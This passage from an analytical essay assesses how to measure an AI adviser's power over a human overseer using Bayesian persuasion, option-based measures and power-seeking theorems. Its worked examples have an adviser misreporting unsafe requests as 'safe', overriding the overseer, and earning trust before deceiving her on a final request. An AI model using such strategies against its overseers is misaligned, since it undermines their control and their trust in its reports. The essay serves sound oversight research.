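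At ε = 0.6, this equals the prosecutor's persuasion value, but for a different reason. The Bayesian judge follows every report, and the prosecutor is limited by how often the evidence can justify a "guilty" report. Oberman's judge follows the recommendation in a random 60 percent of cases, with or without evidence. If the adviser always recommends conviction, then out of every 100 defendants the judge convicts 18 who are guilty and 42 who are innocent, and is right 46 percent of the time. The Bayesian judge also convicts 60, but is right 70 percent of the time.

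Oberman acknowledges that his model leaves out people who use the content of the advice to form their own plan. His example is a driver who guesses from a recommended turn that there is traffic ahead and picks another route. Bayesian persuasion describes this response, so each model covers what the other omits. At ε = 1, an adviser whose recommendations cover every possible action has the same power as someone who acts directly, so Oberman's measure gives the forger and a fully trusted adviser the same score.

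Oberman measures the human's power by the best payoff she can guarantee whatever messages the adviser sends. He assumes that when she does not follow the advice, her choices cannot depend on the messages. He proves that greater reliance on the adviser never raises this guarantee, whatever she wants, if the adviser can recommend anything she could have done herself. This is because an adviser with more influence can copy one with less by using the extra influence to tell her to do what she would have done anyway.

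Suppose the judge wants just verdicts and the adviser doesn't know who is guilty. Without advice, she acquits everyone and is right 70 percent of the time. The worst thing the adviser can do is to recommend conviction every time, which leaves her right with probability

0.7(1 − ε) + 0.3ε = 0.7 − 0.4ε

The judge's guarantee is 50 percent at ε = 0.5 and 30 percent at ε = 1. It depends on what the adviser could say, so it falls just as much when the adviser is honest. Oberman connects this definition to the republican idea in political philosophy that a person is unfree if she is at the mercy of someone else's will, even when that person treats her well. The earlier theorem that free information cannot hurt a Bayesian does not apply here, because it assumes the judge can always ignore a report, and this judge has partly stopped doing so.

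### Inputs and questions

Some of these measures need only a record of what people believed or did, while others need a model of how people would respond to messages nobody has sent.

| Measure | What it needs | The question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion value | Prior, receiver's payoffs, sender's goal, commitment | How much can a sender get by choosing what the receiver learns? |
| Mutual information | Prior and signal | How much does a signal reduce uncertainty? |
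| Squared belief movement | Beliefs before and after each report | How far do beliefs move, and is this consistent with Bayes' rule? |
| Frankel and Kamenica's value of information | Beliefs before and after, receiver's payoffs | How much does the news improve her decision? |
| Transfer empowerment | Receiver's response to each message | How strongly could a sender's messages determine her action? |
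| Social influence | How often each message and action occur together | How strongly do her actions depend on the messages he actually sends? |
| Media power | Each voter's news sources and an assumption about naivety | How large a lead could a biased owner overturn? |
| Oberman's deviation measure | Reliance, default behaviour and the adviser's possible messages | How far could an adviser move behaviour from its default? |
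| Oberman's guaranteed value | Reliance, possible actions and messages, and the person's goals | What can she still secure whatever the adviser says? |

Like the persuasion value, transfer empowerment, media power and Oberman's deviation measure quantify what a sender could do. But in the calculations above, the receiver responds to each message in the same way however the sender chooses his messages, whereas the persuasion value assumes that she takes his strategy into account.

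## Adding the persuasion value to an option-based power measure

An AI system can get what it wants by acting itself or by persuading someone else to act. Option-based power measures can reflect both, but they do not show how much of the score comes from each. One could therefore try to add a term for persuasion, and the argument for using the persuasion value goes as follows:

1. Influence over other people's beliefs is a form of power.
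2. Option-based scores do not show how much of an agent's power comes from this influence.
3. The persuasion value is the most an agent can gain by influencing beliefs alone.
4. The persuasion value is in the same units as an option-based score.
5. So the two can be added to give the agent's total power.

Nobody seems to have published this proposal, though several papers come close. Yachbes and Tardos model a misaligned AI as the sender and a human as the receiver, but they bound the human's payoff and do not measure the AI's power. Cheng and You base their tests of language models on the persuasion value but do not link it to a power measure. *Roadmap on Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment and Governance in Sociotechnical Systems* (2024) applies Bayesian persuasion to alignment with the roles reversed, so that a human sends information to influence an AI. Oberman measures an adviser's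 power, but only over people who comply with advice, and he leaves out what they might infer from it.

To test the argument, suppose an AI adviser reports on requests that a human overseer can approve or reject. The numbers come from the prosecutor example. 30 percent of the requests are safe. The overseer wants to approve the safe requests and reject the rest, and she considers both kinds of mistake equally bad. The adviser knows which requests are safe and wants as many approvals as possible. Without a report, the overseer rejects everything. If the adviser commits to calling all of the safe requests and 3/7 of the unsafe ones "safe", the overseer approves 60 percent of requests.

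### Whether influence over beliefs is power

Under Robert Dahl's 1957 definition, one party has power over another insofar as it can change what the other would otherwise do. Oberman regards this definition as a prose version of his own measure. The adviser has power in this sense because the overseer approves 60 percent of requests and would otherwise approve none. *Artificial Influence* (2023) describes how, if machines held most of society's persuasive power, people's beliefs might come to depend on the few people who run the machines, or to suit the machines' own incentives.

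Even if the evidence is what changes the overseer's mind, the adviser has power over the overseer because it chooses which facts reach them. A thermometer has no such power over the people who read it, because it doesn't choose what to show. With the same requests and the same overseer, the adviser's choice can move the approval rate anywhere from 0 to 60 percent.

Anyone trying to reduce the adviser's power needs to know whether it persuades the overseer or bypasses her, because the two routes need different remedies. Removing the adviser's access to the approval system does nothing about persuasion. Giving the overseer an independent check that is right 80 percent of the time cuts the persuasion gain from 0.6 to 0.12, but the adviser can still use its access to bypass her. The distinction may not matter to someone who cares only about how many unsafe requests get through.

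The distinction matters most for "boxed" systems, which developers try to make safe by letting them only answer questions. Oberman notes a long-standing worry that a persuasive boxed system can still act through the person who reads its answers. An option-based score whose model ends at the system's output would not count this influence.

### Whether the persuasion value isolates that influence

The persuasion gain is a better term to add than the persuasion value because it leaves out whatever an agent would get without changing anyone's beliefs. The persuasion value includes this amount, as in the example of the prosecutor with the stolen seal, so the claim that it is the most an agent can gain through beliefs alone needs correcting.

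The gain is still a ceiling only for an overseer who updates her beliefs correctly. If she doesn't, the adviser may be able to exceed it. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) points out that no single model of biased updating gives the best strategies in every persuasion problem, so an evaluator who assumes the wrong bias may get the ceiling wrong. The gain also assumes that the adviser can commit to a strategy, without which he may gain nothing, and it leaves out any influence on the overseer's goals. It doesn't measure past success either, since it is zero once the adviser has convinced her.

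A defender of the proposal can reply that every power measure depends on a model of how other people behave. The evaluator could report 0.6 for an overseer who knows the adviser's rule and updates correctly, and separate figures for other overseers. This reply seems fair, but the measure would then need a different persuasion term for each kind of overseer.

### Whether the units match

The persuasion gain is in units of the sender's payoff, which suits POWER because POWER is also built from payoffs. However, POWER averages over many reward functions, and the gain of 0.6 is for one goal. The comparable figure is the gain averaged over the same reward functions, which was 0.085 in the earlier calculation with four independent uniform rewards.

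Empowerment and individual power are measured in bits, so adding a persuasion value of 0.6 approvals per request to 1 bit gives a meaningless number. The persuasion value can be converted for use in individual power, which Heitzig and Potham build from capabilities, the probabilities of attaining each goal. If the adviser gets 1 for attaining a goal and 0 otherwise, its persuasion value for that goal is also a probability of attaining it, so it can serve as the capability.

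Suppose the candidate goals are approval and rejection. The adviser can get an approval with probability 0.6 and a rejection with probability 1. With ζ = 2 and no discounting, its individual power is log₂(0.36 + 1), or about 0.44 bits. If it could not send reports, this would be log₂(0 + 1) = 0 bits, and if it made the decisions itself, it would be 1 bit. So persuasion gives it 0.44 bits. (Heitzig and Potham's capability is a forecast of what someone would achieve, so this figure assumes that the adviser would actually use its best rule for each goal.)

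Adding the two scores may not be justified, even when both are in bits. One of Heitzig and Potham's axioms makes power additive across games that do not interact, but persuading the overseer and bypassing her are two ways of influencing the same decision.

### Adding the two scores

Suppose the adviser can also override the overseer, but only for a random 20 percent of requests. Override alone gets it 20 percent of approvals, and persuasion alone gets it 60 percent. The sum is 0.8, but with both methods it gets

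0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68

The sum counts 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 twice, because the overseer would have approved 60 percent of the overridden requests anyway. If the adviser could override half of the requests, the sum would be 1.1, but an approval rate can't exceed 1.

The size of the error depends on how persuasion and override interact. If the adviser can choose which 20 percent of requests to override, it will pick ones that persuasion would not get approved. Of every 100 requests, it then gets 60 approved by persuasion and another 20 by override, so the sum of 0.8 is correct. The sum is too low if approval needs both the overseer's signature and a digital key. Persuasion alone then gets no requests approved, and neither does the key alone, so the two separate scores add up to zero, but an adviser with both gets 60 percent approved.

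One could define the persuasion term as whatever persuasion adds to the adviser's other powers. With random override, this is 0.68 − 0.2 = 0.48, and the total is correct by construction. But if we count persuasion first, its term is 0.6 and override adds only 0.08. Averaging over both orders gives 0.54 for persuasion and 0.14 for override. Unless we always count persuasion first, the adviser's persuasion score depends on its access to the approval system, even if its reports and audience stay the same.

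The option-based score may already include persuasion. If the overseer follows every report under the modeller's transition probabilities, the adviser's POWER is 2/3, the same as that of an agent that makes every decision itself. Adding the average persuasion gain of 0.085 raises the adviser's score to about 0.75, so the adviser would appear more powerful than that agent, which needs no one's agreement.

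### Including the overseer's response in the model

We can avoid counting anything twice by putting both methods in one model. *Sequential Information Design* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) does this for a sender who faces a series of decisions, combining Bayesian persuasion with a Markov decision process in a model called the Markov persuasion process. One of the paper's examples is a ride-sharing platform that knows where passengers are waiting but cannot order its freelance drivers to go there.

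At each step h, a new receiver arrives. Both players see the state s of the environment, but only the sender sees a further fact ω. The sender publicly commits to a rule for recommending actions, and the receiver takes an action a. The next state s′ depends on s, ω and a. Wu and colleagues assume that receivers are myopic, meaning that each cares only about the current decision. The sender's best total payoff from step h onwards is then

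V_h(s) = maximum over obeyed rules of the average of [v_h(s, ω, a) + V_{h+1}(s′)]

Here v_h is the sender's payoff at that step, and an obeyed rule is one whose recommendations the receiver is willing to follow. Without the restriction to obeyed rules, the formula would be the ordinary one for an agent that chooses the actions itself.

For example, suppose the adviser reports on three requests, each to a different overseer, and approving an unsafe request closes the programme for good. We can work backwards from the last request:

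- For the third request, the adviser has nothing to lose. It uses the 3/7 rule and expects 0.6 approvals.
- For the second, getting an unsafe request approved gains it 1 and costs it the 0.6 it could expect later. It still uses the 3/7 rule and expects 1.02 approvals from the last two requests.
- For the first, getting an unsafe request approved would gain it 1 and cost it 1.02. It therefore tells the truth, and expects 1.32 approvals in all.

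A separate persuasion gain of 0.6 for each request would add up to 1.8. The combined model gives a lower figure because using persuasion on one request can make the adviser lose later ones.

The same model can include the override. If the state specifies whether the adviser controls the current request, the adviser's average payoff is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68, which is correct. To find persuasion's contribution, the modeller can recompute the payoff with uninformative reports and subtract it from 0.68, which leaves 0.48. This contribution again depends on the adviser's other powers.

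In Wu and colleagues' model, the state describes the environment and each receiver arrives with a given prior. If the same overseer returns, her current belief must be part of the state. Ashkenazi-Golan, Hernández and colleagues (2022), in *Markovian Persuasion with Two States*, study a sender who informs one agent over time about a fact that keeps changing. They find that the sender does best by considering future payoffs as well as the current one. Depending on what the agent believes, the sender either reveals nothing or splits the agent's belief into two posteriors.

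### An overseer with a fixed response

A combined model gives wrong results if it fixes the overseer's response to each message. Suppose the modeller observes the adviser using the 3/7 rule and records that the overseer approves every request the adviser calls "safe". An algorithm that optimises the adviser's policy will then have the adviser call every request "safe", and will predict an approval rate of 100 percent. But if the overseer knew about the new rule, she would learn nothing from the reports and would reject everything. The highest approval rate the adviser can get with a rule she would still follow is 60 percent.

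The human-power measures use a similar assumption. Heitzig and Potham model people's behaviour with a policy that does not depend on the robot's policy. They do not assume that people respond optimally to the robot's policy, because people cannot observe it. This is a reasonable way to measure what a person can achieve alongside a given robot, but using the same model to measure the robot's power over that person could greatly exaggerate that power. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues likewise point out that their results for a modelled human apply to the actual human only as far as the model is accurate.

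The figure of 100 percent would be right if the overseer mistakenly believed that the adviser follows the 3/7 rule, because the overseer would then approve everything. In Heitzig and Potham's model, people can also learn from the robot's past behaviour, because the state can record it. Suppose the overseer approves whatever the adviser calls "safe" until an approved request proves unsafe, and then rejects everything. With five requests, an adviser that calls them all "safe" can expect about 1.4 approvals, and one that always tells the truth can expect 1.5. The adviser's best plan is to tell the truth about the first four and call the last one "safe" whether or not it is, which gives an expected 4 × 0.3 + 1 = 2.2 approvals, or 0.44 per request.

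The same plan gives an approval rate of 100 percent with a single request, but little more than 30 percent with a great many. So a model in which the overseer reacts to the adviser's record can give a figure above or below the persuasion value of 60 percent, depending on how long they work together, and would match it only by coincidence. To get the persuasion value, a modeller has to let the adviser choose whole reporting rules and let the overseer's response depend on the rule.

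### Reporting two scores

The simplest alternative is to report the adviser's direct power and its persuasion gain side by side, here 0.2 and 0.6. The modeller has to compute direct power with the overseer held at her default action, so that the option-based score excludes what the adviser achieves through its reports. The modeller then computes the persuasion gain as if the adviser could not override anyone. This way, neither number changes when the adviser gets more of the other kind of power.

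Two scores do not always give a ranking. For example, a second adviser can override half of all requests at random and has a persuasion gain of 0.3, but its overseer approves a request only when she is certain it is safe. The two scores add up to 0.8 for both advisers, while the actual approval rate is 68 percent for the first and 65 percent for the second. Someone who worries mainly about systems that bypass human decisions might still consider the second adviser more dangerous.

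The table shows the results for the adviser that can override 20 percent of requests.

| Construction | Result | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Add the two scores | 0.8 | Counts 0.12 twice |
| One model, overseer's response to each message fixed | 1 | Ignores what she knows about the adviser's rule |
| One model, overseer knows the rule | 0.68 | Needs a second calculation to show persuasion's share |
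| Report both scores | 0.2 and 0.6 | Gives no single ranking |

The combined model in which the overseer knows the rule is best for predicting outcomes, if someone can build it. The two separate scores seem more useful for deciding what to do about a system, because each corresponds to a different remedy.

### Oberman's four criteria

Oberman sets four conditions for a measure of power between a person and an AI adviser. The measure should not depend on a probability distribution over reward functions. It should measure steering, the ability to change outcomes, and ignore how good the outcomes already are. It should be zero when the adviser's messages have no effect, and equal a direct agent's power when the person complies fully. It should also lead to a measure of loss that compares what the person could have attained at the start with what she actually attains.

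He finds that POWER fails the first two conditions. An agent that gets high rewards whatever it does has high POWER, even though it does not steer anything. Even the dead end in the earlier example has a POWER of 1/2. Empowerment fails the condition on loss because it is measured in bits, which do not show what a person can still attain by her own standards.

The same tests give different results for the persuasion value, the persuasion gain and the inducible set:

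| Condition | Persuasion value | Persuasion gain | Inducible set |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distribution over rewards | Met for one named goal | Met for one named goal | Met |
| Steering and not luck | Failed | Met for one goal | Met |
| Zero when messages have no effect | Failed | Met | Met (a single point) |
| Direct agent's power under full compliance | Met | Met with a fixed default action | Met |
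| Measure of the person's loss | Failed | Failed | Met, but the loss is never positive |

All three still need a prior over the facts, such as the 30 percent chance that a request is safe. The condition rules out only distributions over the agent's possible goals, so a persuasion value or gain averaged over those goals would fail it.

Like POWER, the persuasion value fails the steering condition because it gives the maximum score to an adviser whose overseer would approve everything anyway. The gain meets the condition, but it can miss steering in other directions. With that overseer, the gain for approvals is zero, although the adviser's reports could make her reject many requests. The inducible set covers steering toward both approval and rejection.

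Bayesian persuasion can represent full compliance with an overseer who gets the same payoff from approving and rejecting, whether or not the request is safe. A Bayesian overseer follows a recommendation only when the evidence justifies it, but this one is indifferent, so she is willing to follow any recommendation. Her inducible set is the entire rectangle of outcomes available to an agent that knows the facts and decides for itself. If her default is still to reject, the gain for an adviser who wants approvals rises to 1, as it would for that agent. The difference between the adviser's power and a direct agent's therefore comes from the Bayesian overseer's own preferences.

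Both the value and the gain describe the adviser's payoff, so neither measures what the overseer loses. The overseer's payoff can be read from the inducible set, but at every point in it she does at least as well as with no report. With the numbers from the prosecutor example, she decides correctly between 70 and 100 percent of the time. If the adviser also overrides a random 20 percent of requests and approves them all, the override alone lowers overall accuracy from 70 percent to 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 62 percent.

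This does not rule out the persuasion gain, because Oberman does not expect a single measure to meet every condition either. His measure of the adviser's power meets the condition on zero and full compliance, and his separate measure of the human's power meets the condition on loss. Pairing the persuasion gain with a measure of what the overseer can still secure would take the same approach.

### Averaging over goals

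Oberman avoids distributions over reward functions because he considers them the weak point of theorems about power-seeking. He cites the philosophers David Thorstad and Christian Tarsney, who have criticised these theorems on somewhat different grounds.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges to the leading power-seeking theorems. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that something would help an agent achieve many goals from the claim that the agent would be willing to pursue it. Writers on AI risk often conflate the two, but he accepts that the first can be true without the second. For example, money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He argues that to support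 fears of catastrophe, one would have to show that many AI agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

Thorstad objects to predictions of what an AI system will do. A persuasion gain of 0.6 describes what the adviser could achieve if it wanted approvals, so the objection does not apply to it. But a high gain averaged over many goals would not show that the adviser is likely to manipulate anyone.

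Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea that power helps with most goals, but objects that earlier theorems assume too much about the agent's goals and circumstances. For instance, they often assume that the agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards, one for each moment. Tarsney's agent instead maximises expected utility in a decision tree, and he represents ignorance of its goals by a random utility function. The function's distribution must treat all outcomes alike, so that swapping the utilities of two outcomes never changes the probability, and must not rule out any region of possible utilities.

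These conditions exclude the earlier distribution in which the sender cares only about the conviction rate, because that distribution rules out every goal that depends on guilt. Four independent uniform rewards satisfy the conditions and give an average gain of 0.085, but many other distributions satisfy them too. If each of the four rewards is instead 0 or 1 with equal probability, the average gain is 0.3 × 7/16, or about 0.131. (Giving all other rewards a tiny probability would satisfy Tarsney's second condition and barely change the result.) Treating outcomes alike therefore doesn't determine the average gain, which is about 50% larger in the second case than in the first.

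Tarsney also proves that no measure of power that is useful in this general sense can rank all of an agent's options. The inducible set has the same limitation, since it can compare two senders only when one set contains the other. But it needs no distribution over goals, so the criticism does not apply to it at all. Nor does the criticism apply to the gain for a single goal, provided that the evaluator knows which goal to worry about. An evaluator who fears an adviser that wants approvals can specify that goal without claiming that most AI systems would have it. Oberman does much the same in studying an adviser rewarded for its user's approval.

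Tarsney argues that power predicts an agent's behaviour better when the agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. In the example, an agent that knows the facts and makes the decisions can reach every outcome the adviser could reach by persuasion, and more, so whatever its goal, it would do at least as well by taking over the decisions as by persuading the overseer. If it is instead choosing between two different kinds of evidence, the better choice depends on its goal.

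### Normalisation

Much of the difference between 0.085 and 0.131 arises because more is at stake when rewards are 0 or 1. An agent that made the decisions itself would gain 0.25 on average with these rewards, compared with 1/6 with uniform rewards. Dividing the persuasion gain by this direct gain gives 0.525 for rewards of 0 or 1 and 0.51 for uniform rewards. For goals that depend only on the approval rate, the ratio is 0.15/0.25 = 0.6. The ratio is 0 when reports have no effect and 1 when persuasion is as good as making the decisions directly.

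An adviser that wants the overseer to be right scores 1 on this ratio, because it gains 0.3 by telling her everything and would gain the same amount by deciding for her. That score may be acceptable, since she follows its advice in every case. But an evaluator who saw only the score might think this adviser the most dangerous one, even though the overseer wants exactly the decisions it leads her to make. The ratio is also undefined for a goal that the overseer already fulfils by default, such as rejecting everything, because both gains are zero.

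### Choosing the decisions

A persuasion gain is calculated for one decision, but an AI adviser may influence thousands of different decisions. Suppose 90 percent of an overseer's decisions are routine, with 5 percent of requests safe, and the other 10 percent have the numbers used so far. The adviser's gain is 0.1 for a routine decision and 0.6 for the others, an average of 0.15. If the evaluator gives each of the other decisions 100 times the weight of a routine one, the average rises to about 0.56. The evaluator's judgement of how much each decision matters can therefore change the score almost fourfold.

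An average also falls when the evaluator includes decisions the adviser has nothing to do with, even though the adviser's influence has not changed. A total does not have this problem, but it grows with the number of decisions, so an adviser with slight influence over a million people can score higher than one with great influence over a single head of government. A modeller faces the same choice with option-based measures when deciding which states to include, and the persuasion gain also requires choices about each person's priors and payoffs.

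### The cost of computing the gain

The computation is easy for a small, explicit problem. The linear program has one unknown for each combination of a state and an action, so the overseer's problem has four. In a Markov persuasion process, Wu and colleagues work backwards from the last step, solving one such program for every state at each step. With 1,000 states and 20 steps, this means 20,000 programs, which is manageable if each is small.

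Dughmi and Xu's hardness result, mentioned earlier, applies to problems with a short description but far too many states to list. For example, a report on 100 features of a request, each present or absent, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states. Approximation can help. Wu and colleagues describe an algorithm for problems with infinitely many facts but finitely many actions. It computes a recommendation for each case as it arises and comes within ε of the best payoff, in time that grows as a power of 1/ε.

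The adviser may also start without knowing the priors, its own payoffs or how the environment changes. Wu and colleagues give an algorithm that learns these as it goes. It is optimistic about payoffs, which encourages exploration, but cautious about priors, making only recommendations that receivers would follow under every prior still consistent with the data. Suppose the adviser knows only that between 25 and 35 percent of requests are safe. It can call at most a third of the unsafe ones "safe", so if the true figure is 30 percent, its approval rate falls from 60 to about 53 percent. Under certain regularity conditions, the total shortfall grows only with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average shortfall approaches zero.

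*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that when messages are free-form text, writing out a full signalling rule and updating exactly becomes intractable. An evaluator can still compute the theoretical ceiling, because a Bayesian receiver needs no more messages than she has actions. But working out how close a real system comes to that ceiling is hard, since the evaluator would need to know how often the system writes each text in each state. The paper suggests maximising the information that a given class of machine receivers can use. That may be a poor substitute if the information is about the state, because the most informative report is often not the most persuasive one, as the prosecutor's case showed.

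The assumption of myopic receivers also affects how much computation is needed. Wu and colleagues report a result by Gan and others that even approximating the sender's best policy is NP-hard when the receiver is far-sighted, so no known algorithm is fast on every such problem. A far-sighted overseer might reject a request she believes is safe to get better reports later. An overseer who works with the same adviser for years has good reason to plan this way, but a Markov persuasion process with a new receiver at every step leaves this out.
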